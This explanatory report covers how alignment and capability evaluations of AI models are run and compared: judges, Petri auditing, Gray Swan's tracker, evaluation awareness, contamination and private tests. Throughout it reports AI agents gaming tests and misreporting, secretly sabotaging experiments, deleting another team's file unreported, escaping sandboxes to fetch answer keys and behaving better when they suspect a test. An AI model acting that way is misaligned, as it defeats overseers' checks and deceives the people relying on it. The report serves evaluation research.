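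The same thing can happen with a judge's threshold. Suppose a judge model rates the deception in 100 transcripts from each of two models, from 0 for none to 1 for flagrant:

| Judge's rating | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 78 | 90 |
| 0.3 to 0.69 | 20 | 3 |
| 0.7 or above | 2 | 7 |

From the same transcripts, a laboratory that counts everything scored 0.3 or higher as deceptive will report 22% for Model X and 10% for Model Y, while one that uses a threshold of 0.7 will report 2% and 7%.

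The mix of scenarios can also reverse the order. Suppose the two models misbehave at these rates:

| Scenario | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 30% | 15% |
| Office task with a conflict of interest | 2% | 10% |

If coding tasks make up 80% of a test suite, Model X averages 24.4% and Model Y 14%. If they make up only 20%, Model X averages 7.6% and Model Y 11%. Model X has the better (lower) average whenever coding tasks make up less than about 35% of the suite. Readers need the rate for each scenario to recalculate the averages for a different mix.

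Models differ in which appeals they resist. OpenAI told models to act as maths tutors who never give away the answer, then tried to persuade them to reveal it. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to outside authority, such as a mention of a programme director, but was more likely to accept a claim that the tutoring rules had just changed. OpenAI's o3 showed the opposite pattern. Each model's score therefore depended on the mix of appeals in the test.

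How often an agent reward hacks, or cheats on a task to pass an automated check, can also depend on what it has already seen, so a cheating rate means little without that history. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents across six frontier models. Among agents that saw an empty shared record of their teammates' work, 33% cheated in the first round, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

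Testers also find many scenarios by searching for failures, which favours models the search didn't target. Lynch and colleagues refined the research scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that another model's low rate may only mean that they didn't find the version of the scenario that would make it fail. The problem is smaller on a virology test, because a question written with one model in mind still has the same right answer for every other model.

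### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal alignment tests on each other's public models, and they published the results together that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public interface and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models because these would have interrupted the tests. The results therefore describe the models more than the products customers use.

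OpenAI ran four groups of tests:

| Group | What the tests involved | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Users try to extract a secret or get the model to break the developer's rules | The Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 |
| Jailbreaks | 60 forbidden requests, each in about 20 disguises, and the maths tutor | o3 and o4-mini generally did better than the Claude models |
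| Hallucination | Factual questions without web access | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
| Scheming | 13 agent scenarios, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

Anthropic tested models for misuse, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), sabotage and self-preservation, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). None of the models appeared seriously misaligned. o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse.

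o4-mini was among the stronger models at resisting OpenAI's disguised requests, but among the more willing to cooperate in Anthropic's simulated misuse. Both findings could be correct, because spotting a disguised request and refusing a harmful task are different abilities, but the findings would seem contradictory if both were filed under "misuse resistance".

OpenAI did not aim for an exact comparison and gives several reasons not to treat the results as one. It had developed almost all the scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, which should have made them harder for OpenAI's models than for Anthropic's. Even so, the two companies' averages were almost the same. Results varied so much between scenarios that one or two could dominate a model's average, so OpenAI also counted the scenarios in which each model never schemed, schemed in under 5% of runs, or schemed in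 under half.

Testing the models under identical conditions wasn't always fair either. OpenAI's models accept a separate developer message, which Claude models don't, so OpenAI left it out of the main comparison. With that message, GPT-4.1 rose above 0.75 on the tutor test and o3 above 0.98. A customer who used the feature would have got better behaviour than the published comparison suggests.

The hallucination results depend on how the scorer treats a refusal. The Claude models made very few false statements about real people, mostly because they declined to answer. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers but also more false ones, so it would rank above the Claude models on correct answers and below them on errors.

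OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and thought that more shared software and standardisation would make another round easier. It said the American and British government institutes could help with this.

### Checking the judge

Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini on the disguised requests, but after reviewing many of the errors by hand, OpenAI attributed most of the gap to mistakes by the automatic grader. In one example, a landlord wanted a professional-sounding way to keep out families and disabled people. Sonnet 4 refused and then listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants, and the grader marked its reply as a success. Opus 4 listed much the same criteria and explained the duty to treat applicants equally, but never said "I won't", and the grader marked its reply as a failure.

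Such mistakes matter most when the behaviour is rare. The rate that a judge reports is

reported rate = t × s + (1 − t) × f

where t is the true rate, s is the share of real cases that the judge catches and f is the share of innocent transcripts that it flags. Suppose Model X deceives users in 2% of runs, and the judge catches 90% of these cases but flags 5% of innocent runs. It will report 1.8% + 4.9% = 6.7%, and almost three-quarters of its flags will be false alarms. If Model Y also deceives users in 2% of runs but writes in a style that sets off false alarms only 1% of the time, the judge will report 2.8%. Model X will look more than twice as deceptive as Model Y when the two are equally so.

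A tester who knows s and f can work backwards:

t = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

For Model X this gives (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 2%. The tester needs separate values for each model, because the judge may misclassify responses in one model's style more often than in another's. OpenAI found grader errors for every model, but more for Claude.

Estimating s takes the most work. In 1,000 runs of Model X, the judge would flag 67 transcripts, 18 of them correctly, and miss two real cases among the other 933. People can read 67 transcripts in a few days, but they would have to read most of the 933 to be confident of finding the two. When CAISI, NIST's evaluation centre, searched its old test logs for cheating, people confirmed every successful case that NIST reported. NIST warns that the search may have missed others, and that its figures reflect what its current tool detected, not how the models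 behave in any absolute sense.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check automatic scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. If a behaviour appears in 2% of transcripts, a sample of 100 would contain about two real cases, far too few to check the scoring. For rare behaviour, it would be better to have people read all the flagged transcripts and a large random sample of the rest. The guidance also doesn't cover evaluations of how models tend to behave, so government institutes have yet to agree on a method for the tests that depend most on a judge.

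Lynch and colleagues used GPT-5.5, one of the twelve models under test, as their judge. Their error bars show how much the rates could change with another 20 runs, but don't account for mistakes by the judge. They put all 240 transcripts from the research scenario online, so anyone who distrusts the judge can rescore them.

Testers can detect some behaviours without a judge. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants ways to cheat in a set of command-line tasks. Software records when an agent uses one, so nobody has to interpret the transcript. However, an agent that invents its own way to cheat may go unrecorded. The approach also suits cheating better than sycophancy or manipulation, which leave no changed file to look for.

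### Open auditing tools: Petri and Bloom

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for alignment tests, in October 2025. One run involves three models:

1. The tester writes a seed instruction, a short description of what to investigate, such as whether an agent will hide a mistake from its manager.
2. An auditor model turns the seed into a conversation with the target, the model under test. Anthropic lets the auditor set the target's system message, send it messages, invent tools and make up their results. It can also write the beginning of the target's reply, or rewind the conversation and try another approach.
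3. A judge model reads the transcript and rates it on several scales from 0 to 1.

The first release included 111 seeds, which Anthropic used to test 14 frontier models. The tests brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse, among other behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, and the current version has more than 170, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

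Petri's public seeds make its tests much easier to find and reuse than a company's internal ones, but the tests still vary because the auditor writes a new conversation each time and adapts it to the target's replies. A better auditor will probably find more misbehaviour in the same target. Two Petri scores are comparable only if the testers used the same seeds, auditor, judge and limits on conversation length, and even then only as averages over many runs.

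Bloom, Anthropic's other open-source tool, examines one chosen behaviour in much more depth than Petri, which covers many. Anthropic integrated the two in Petri's third version, and also separated the auditor's software from the target's so that testers can adjust one without changing the other.

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Lynch and colleagues, who come from Anthropic, the institute and two other organisations, used it for the research and fraud scenarios. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that also maintains Inspect, so that other laboratories will see Petri's results as neutral. This should make it easier for a competitor to adopt the tool, although whoever runs it still chooses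 the auditor, judge and seeds.

### One outside tester for many laboratories

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The company's staff write the tracker's safety tests and run new models on them as they come out. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models, although not every model has been run on every benchmark. At launch, 20 had been run on the reward hacking test.

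The test described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and each variant is repeated five times. Agents count as cheating if they tamper with the scorer, reach the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or cross a boundary they should have respected. One agent, asked to free space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

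GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash most, at 62.8%. Faisal reports that the seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. Rates varied widely among Google's models, with the newer Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 8.0% and 18.6%. One tester applied the same definition of cheating to all twenty models, so these rates support comparisons that the developers' separate reports don't.

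These cheating rates are harder to compare with those from other organisations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers capability tests, in which cheating included looking up solutions online and attacking systems outside the task. In AISI's hacking tests, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to the Chinese-language report *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊* (茄子, 2026). AISI counted attempts on hacking tasks, CAISI reported successful cheating on older benchmarks, and Gray Swan counts cheating on ordinary work. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the difference between GPT-5.4's 14.1% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% comes from a better model and how much from a different test.

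Organisations also name and classify behaviours differently. OpenAI counted reward hacking as a form of scheming in 2025, whereas Gray Swan lists it under loss of control. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", which a search for "scheming" or "reward hacking" could easily miss.

Gray Swan publishes each model's score, how it calculates the score, a page on its methods, a change log and a way to report errors. It releases its charts and their data under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit, which is more than most evaluation results offer. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the test or judge whether the agent with the full file store behaved badly or had unclear instructions.

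A low average can also hide a problem concentrated in one scenario. Gray Swan's score is the mean over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in 20% of its runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, the same as a model that cheated in 0.8% of its runs of every scenario. A company planning to use a model for work like that one scenario would want to know which pattern produced its score.

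### Models that recognise a test

In OpenAI's half of the 2025 exercise, o3 received a coding task with an impossible speed requirement. In its reasoning, o3 called the task "likely a honeypot", meaning bait, and concluded that it should escalate the problem instead of cheating. This good behaviour is weak evidence of what o3 would do if it did not suspect a test. Researchers call such suspicion evaluation awareness. OpenAI warned that it makes results harder to interpret and quoted examples from the reasoning of o3 and Opus 4, but did not report how often it occurred.

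Lynch and colleagues counted the runs in which each model wrote that it might be in an evaluation. In the research scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 12 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 5, and the other companies' models in 2 at most. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a test and 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. These numbers are too small to show whether suspecting a test affected its behaviour, but they give no sign that suspicion improved it.

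Another model might. Suppose a model cheats in 5% of runs when it suspects a test and 30% when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test 60% of the time. Its measured rate will be

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%

If the model never suspected a test in real use, it would cheat twice as often there as in the evaluation. If its successor had the same cheating rates when it did and didn't suspect a test, but recognised 90% of tests, its measured rate would fall to 7.5%. The developer could then announce that cheating had halved, although nothing had changed for users.

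Published counts of evaluation awareness are probably too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model never mentioned a test, but add that this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness. Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't can also mislead. The auditor may have written a less convincing scenario in some runs, and whatever revealed the test could have changed the model's behaviour in other ways.

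The main remedy for models recognising a test is to make the test more realistic. Dish, Anthropic's add-on for Petri, runs tests with the system prompt and scaffold that the model has in real use. This should give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. It also makes results harder to share, because developers may not want to publish their real prompts, and harder to compare, because each model would be tested with a different prompt and scaffold.

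Publishing test scenarios could make them easier for models to recognise, since future models may train on the scenarios and on discussions of them. Lynch and colleagues' 240 transcripts are useful for checking the judge, but they also contain many examples of staged sabotage tests. Petri reduces the risk somewhat because its auditor writes the conversation from a seed, so a model trained on the seed has not seen the conversation itself. The model may still learn to recognise the kind of situation, such as an overruled agent that happens to find an unguarded file.

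### What an alignment record needs

A capability record, with the model, settings, harness and items, leaves out much of what determined the results above. These fields would fill most of the gaps:

| Field | What it should contain | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The full definition, including whether attempts and disclosed actions count | Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 change places when the definition changes |
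| Standard | The document or rule that defines right behaviour | Testers disagree about whether an agent should report fraud |
| Scenario results | A code, weight, number of runs and rate for each scenario | An average of 0.8% can hide a rate of 20% |
| Scenario origin | Which models the tester developed it against | A low rate may mean that nobody searched for that model's weakness |
| Surroundings | Safeguards, system prompt, and what the agent had already seen | Earlier exposure to a cheat raised cheating from 32% to 70% |
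| Auditor | Snapshot, instructions and limits | A stronger auditor may find more misbehaviour |
| Judge | Snapshot, instructions, threshold, and error rates for each tested model | False alarms can create a gap between equal models |
| Evaluation awareness | How the tester looked for it, its frequency, and the rates with and without it | A model that recognises more tests can look safer |
| Exposure | Whether and when the scenario became public | Later models may have trained on it |

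*Every Eval Ever* can already record the judge's details, but it allows only one model per record, which leaves no proper place for an auditor.

A laboratory could publish all these fields without revealing a scenario, except for a few details of the surroundings and the instructions to the auditor and judge. Gray Swan, for example, could list a model's rate on "scenario 14" without saying what happens in it. The judge's error rates would take the most work to produce, because people have to read transcripts from every tested model. A laboratory with little time could start with the models whose scores are closest together, because a few grading mistakes can change their order.

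## Contamination: what happens when test items are published

When a lab publishes its test items, outsiders can rerun the test and check it for mistakes. Publication can also cause contamination, in which later models train on the items and their scores may then reflect memory as well as ability.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs for models to fix that OpenAI released in August 2024, shows both effects. Users of the public test discovered that agents could look up the later fix in the code's history. Engineers working for OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model often failed. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of them had serious flaws, although three experts had reviewed every problem before release. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the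 official fix or exact details of the task text for some problems. The company stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same.

Faulty test items can reward memory. For example, the hidden checks for one problem required a parameter called "edit_only", which the instructions never mentioned. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. An equally skilled model without that memory would probably have failed.

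Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is on a dangerous-capability evaluation, so a developer may restrict it unnecessarily. The error is more dangerous on an alignment evaluation, where a model that has trained on the scenarios may look better behaved than it is.

### How test items reach training data

The simplest route is a direct copy. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models, which had learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants, a few solved examples and a question from each of 20 benchmarks. It then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to write out other items from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced one programming problem down to the misspelling "examble". The table gives the share of items that three of the models wrote out in full:

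| Benchmark | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 73.8% | 9.1% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 85.4% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K (primary-school maths) | 80.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| GPQA-Main (hard science) | 34.6% | 0% | 0% |

All four tests have been public for years, so DeepSeek's low figures suggest that a developer can keep most copies out of its training data, or at least train a model that doesn't reproduce them verbatim.

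One copy of a test in the training data may be enough to have an effect. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text containing different numbers of copies of a maths test. With a single copy, the models' prediction error fell below the lowest level they had estimated was possible with clean text.

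Paraphrases are harder to filter out because they share few exact phrases with the original. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) also found that training on duplicates of some items raised scores on other items from the same benchmark that the model had never seen.

Developers can also use a published test as a pattern for new training questions, as *What information should AI evaluators share?* warns. The paper is from ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI safety institute. A language model could write thousands of virology questions in the style of the public ones, and a search of the training data for the original items would not find them. Training on the new questions might teach Model X some virology, but its score would probably rise faster than its wider knowledge.

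### Agents that look up the answer

An agent with internet access can find an answer during the test itself, even if the designers wrote the test after the model finished training. When CAISI searched its old logs, it confirmed these cases:

| Test | What the agent did | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking tasks | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | GPT-5 (3 cases), o3 (1) |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Read a later version of the code that contained the fix | o3 (2) |
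| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Removed checks or wrote code that suited only the tests | o4-mini (5) |
| CVE-Bench, 15 hacking tasks | Caused the required damage without using the specified vulnerability | Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1, GPT-4o |

In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a carefully built request that would trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader counted this as a success. That outcome might also serve a real attacker, but it is not evidence that GPT-4o could exploit the vulnerability. NIST's *Background*, which introduces these cases, therefore defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model understood the rules.

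Agents can still find answers when internet access is blocked. CAISI found that agents had discovered one Cybench flag in a configuration file left in the test environment.

Successful cheating was fairly rare in these logs, which date from 2025 or earlier, but attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded. Cheating has been a bigger problem with newer models. AISI reports that it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a security firm accidentally left a test of Kimi K3 open to the internet, and the model downloaded the benchmark's answer key from GitHub. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an evaluation.

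Research agents can come across answers during an ordinary search. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how an agent called Tongyi DeepResearch answered six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older set, the agent retrieved pages containing the answer for almost a quarter of the questions, then answered about 97% of those correctly. The team estimates that leaks raised overall scores by at most 4%, partly because the agent would have got many of the questions right anyway.

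### Detection methods and their blind spots

A developer can search its training data for passages that resemble test items. *IronLLM* (2026) describes such a check for a family of small language models. Software looked for five-word sequences that the training data shared with benchmark questions, and people inspected borderline cases. For the data that taught the models to follow instructions, the software also compared meanings, which can catch paraphrases. Outsiders can't repeat this check without the training data. Reddy (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did not have that access and used text overlap to flag 13.8% of 513 sampled MMLU questions. Such a match suggests that a question was available to train on, but not that a particular model was trained on it.

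Test designers can make benchmark items easier to find in training data by putting a canary string, a unique code, in every file of a benchmark. A developer can then remove any document that contains the code. If a model can produce the code, it has probably trained on at least one such document. *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the string from BIG-bench, the benchmark that popularised the idea. Google chooses not to filter on canary strings and uses other methods to remove benchmark data. The string also appears in blog posts about evaluation, so a model may have learned it without seeing any test items.

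A model's failure to produce a canary string is also weak evidence that it was not trained on the test items. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) planted strings in training data and found that recall depended on how often and how late in training they appeared. A string that appeared a few times late in training could be recalled better than one that appeared many times early on. In addition, someone who copies the questions into a forum post will usually omit the string.

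Likelihood tests measure the probability a model assigns to the exact wording of an item, which should be higher if the model has trained on that text. But a model may also assign high probability to an ordinary sentence that it hasn't trained on, and many closed models don't provide these probabilities. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, add that later reinforcement learning can hide the signs of contamination.

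In a related test, the model has to restore a part removed from an item, such as an answer option. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three were much worse at this on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. Some correct guesses on the new questions probably came from patterns in how the options were written, so a correct guess doesn't prove that a model has seen the item.

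Complete recitation, as with ERNIE, is much stronger evidence, but it doesn't show how far memorization raised the score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recalculates each score with every recited item marked wrong. ERNIE's average falls from 85.2 to 68.6, which moves it from first to last among the four models.

This correction goes too far, because a model may be able to solve an item it has memorised. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100 to 3.7 only because it had recited all but 3.7% of the problems. The published figures imply that it solved about 86% of the GSM8K problems it had not recited, compared with 91% of the whole test. On OpenBookQA, the equivalent figures are 97% and 99%. ERNIE may have memorised some of those items without reciting them, so these figures don't establish its real ability either, and measuring that would require new items.

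### Comparing old items with fresh ones

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, in the style of GSM8K. The worst models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's exact wording tended to show larger drops, though the relationship was moderate.

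The comparison is convincing because the team checked that the new problems were no harder:

- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones.
- Two models released before GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

Contamination didn't mean that a model had no ability. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

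Recent evidence on agents is more worrying but harder to interpret. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two agents on 89 public programming tasks and on altered versions from MaxxBench, a benchmark that changes the requirements or the starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% on the public tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The agents may have overfitted to the public tasks, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder, and the comparison includes no model known to be uncontaminated.

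Terminal-Bench 4.0 provides more direct evidence. One of its tasks asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and sets no limits on the singers' ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. A judge model also found unstated rules of this kind in its normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3. Guessing could explain some of these rules, since choirs have conventional ranges, but it is unlikely to explain a result from Schaeffer and Räuker, whose audit the paper repeats. They edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and the model kept following the old one.

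Contamination doesn't always change model rankings much. Xiao and Cheng compared the scores of 47 models, from the Llama 3 generation and earlier, on original and paraphrased items from four benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. On GSM8K, a model that researchers had deliberately contaminated fell 17 places, so the method could detect large differences. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination had raised most models' scores by similar amounts, but the rankings would also have matched if there had been little contamination.

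ERNIE's recitations show that newer models can differ far more. Even if contamination inflated every model's score equally, it would matter for safety, because developers usually compare a dangerous-capability score with a fixed threshold, not with other models' scores.

### Interpreting an 18-point gap

Suppose Model X scores 80% on 400 public virology items and 62% on 200 held-out ones. The standard error of the difference is

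√(0.80 × 0.20 / 400 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 200) ≈ 0.04

so the gap is 18 points, give or take about 8. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

If the designers wrote all 600 items together and chose the 200 at random, the two sets should be about equally hard, and contamination becomes the main suspect. But designers often write held-out items later, and the new ones may be harder. To find out, a tester can run other models on both sets. Suppose Model V finished training before the test existed, and auditors have checked Model W's training data. Their results could follow either of these patterns:

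| Model | Public items | Held-out items, if these are harder | Held-out items, if Model X is contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 55% | 33% | 54% |
| W | 72% | 51% | 71% |
| X | 80% | 62% | 62% |

Model X scores 18 points lower on the held-out items than on the public ones. If the held-out items are harder, the clean models lose 21 or 22 points, so difficulty alone can explain Model X's loss. If Model X is contaminated, the clean models lose only one point each, and about 17 of the 18 points Model X loses probably came from exposure to the public items. In that case, Model X also drops behind Model W.

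The losses in the harder case differ slightly even though all three models face the same increase in difficulty. In the item response formula, for example, raising the difficulty b by 0.9 lowers one model's score from 80% to 62% and another's from 55% to 33%. The fairest comparison is therefore with clean models of similar ability.

Skipping this step can produce false accusations of contamination. Xiao and Cheng found that clean models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased items from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, because the paraphrases were harder for every model.

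Real comparisons are rarely as clean as the invented one. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it published these scores on one public programming test and one private one:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 |

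DeepSeek's gap looks suspicious next to GPT-5.5's but ordinary next to GPT-5.4 mini's. PortBench also tests a different skill, rewriting command-line tools in another programming language, and none of these models is known to be free of SWE-bench Verified contamination, so the table can't show how much of any gap comes from contamination. The private tests still affected the overall estimate of how far V4 Pro trails American models. DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI's wider set of tests put it about eight months behind.

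### Remedies, and what they cost outsiders

The most direct remedy is to keep the items private. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation and grammar benchmark, publishes a leaderboard and a few sample questions but not the test, so outsiders can't rerun it. The same is true of Gray Swan's tracker. The items are also not fully private if the tester has to send them to a developer's servers to test a closed model. Zhang and colleagues thought developers usually don't train on such data, but kept back a few extra problems in case any did.

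Fresh items avoid this problem at first. In an experiment in *CoEval* (2026), a tiny model that had memorised 200 public science questions scored 100% on them, while GPT-4o-mini scored 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 81% and the tiny model 74%, although a gap that small could be chance. However, each new set may differ in difficulty or measure something slightly different, which makes scores from different years harder to compare. Fresh items also don't stay fresh for agents that can search the web, which can acquire a benchmark the same day it is generated, according to *Benchmark Contamination* (2026).

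Encryption burdens outsiders the least. The designer publishes an encrypted file and gives the password to anyone who wants to run the test. OpenAI recommends this method, which keeps the questions away from software that collects web pages for training. But a developer with the password can still train on the items, and one careless user can undo the protection by posting the decrypted file.

A designer can also promise to publish the items later. Zhang and colleagues committed to releasing GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Outsiders can then check old results, but by that time the test is no longer useful for new models.

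Tests of agents need further controls, because a private test can still leak through its environment. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes moving coding tests offline. In hacking tests, agents may install software packages and visit approved websites. CAISI also recommends removing leftover solutions, adding hidden checks and reading transcripts for violations. Testers need to publish these restrictions because they can lower scores. CAISI had to read transcripts that others had posted to learn that they had run SWE-bench Verified offline.

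### NIST's blind tests

A trusted body can keep the test data and run everyone's models itself instead of sending items to developers. NIST started such a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Data providers submit a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Developers who volunteer submit models, and NIST runs them on the same data and scores them with the same measures. NIST (2026) plans a public leaderboard that names each model and gives its scores and their uncertainty.

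In terms of the FAIR principles, this arrangement makes the results easy to find and compare while the data remain closed. NIST promises in its *AITE FAQ* to protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't classified.

So far, AITE covers little that matters for AI safety. It began with results from one example model on three image-analysis tasks, which NIST's *AITE Overview* describes:

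| Task | Number of trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting images used to control quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking images of variations in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public-safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost |

None of them tests a dangerous capability or how a model tends to behave. NIST hopes to host hundreds of tasks eventually but plans to accept only a very limited number in the first phase. It warns that scores on the current tasks may not carry over to new ones. AITE shows how blind safety evaluations could work, but it doesn't yet include any.

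### Checking a private test, and deciding how much to withhold

When a test is private, only its designers, its host and the people they invite can check the items for errors. Careful designers can find many errors themselves. For GSM1k, a second group solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and only 1,419 of 2,108 problems passed this check. Later quality checks removed another 44. SWE-bench Verified had also passed an expert review, but engineers still found serious faults after its release.

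A private test therefore needs reviewers who did not write it. They could come from another government institute, since ISED suggests that evaluators share sensitive details with trusted bodies under suitable controls. Similar arrangements already exist for items too dangerous to publish. CAISI suggests releasing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks. If the designers choose that subset at random, outsiders can estimate the error rate in the unpublished items, but they still can't tell which ones are wrong.

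ISED recommends that evaluators always keep some items back, both to detect contamination and to have at least one clean score. It calls the right amount "an open question under active debate among third-party evaluators". Statistics can narrow the choice. For a test of 500 items on which a clean model scores about 70%, the 95% margins of error would be roughly:

| Items withheld | Margin on the held-out score | Margin on the gap between public and held-out scores |
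|---|---|---|
| 50 (10%) | ±13 points | ±13 points |
| 100 (20%) | ±9 | ±10 |
| 250 (50%) | ±6 | ±8 |
| 400 (80%) | ±4 | ±10 |

Withholding half the items is best for detecting a gap between scores on published and withheld items, though withholding a fifth is almost as good. A laboratory that mainly needs an accurate score unaffected by contamination should withhold more, but this leaves outsiders fewer items to inspect.

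Synthetic data strengthen the case for withholding more of the test. If a developer trains on questions modelled on the public items, Model X's score may rise on both the public and private sets, and the gap between them will understate the contamination. ISED concludes that evaluators can substantially reduce the risk only by withholding a large proportion of the test. They could still publish a few sample items and full metadata, and release each private set when they replace it.

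## Hazardous information: what can be shared, and with whom

Test designers also withhold items because someone could use them to cause harm. Unlike a contaminated test, which designers can replace, published instructions for making a weapon cannot be taken back. ISED notes that an effective test of weapons or hacking knowledge may need detailed questions with correct answers, so the most effective tests can also be the most dangerous to publish.

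Publication can do harm in two ways. An information hazard is true information that helps someone cause harm. An attention hazard is publicity that draws people to a dangerous idea, even if they learn nothing new from it. Specialists have not agreed on how serious a hazard must be to justify secrecy. At a National Academies workshop, James Diggans, a biosecurity specialist, called for more formal norms on what counts as a significant information hazard.

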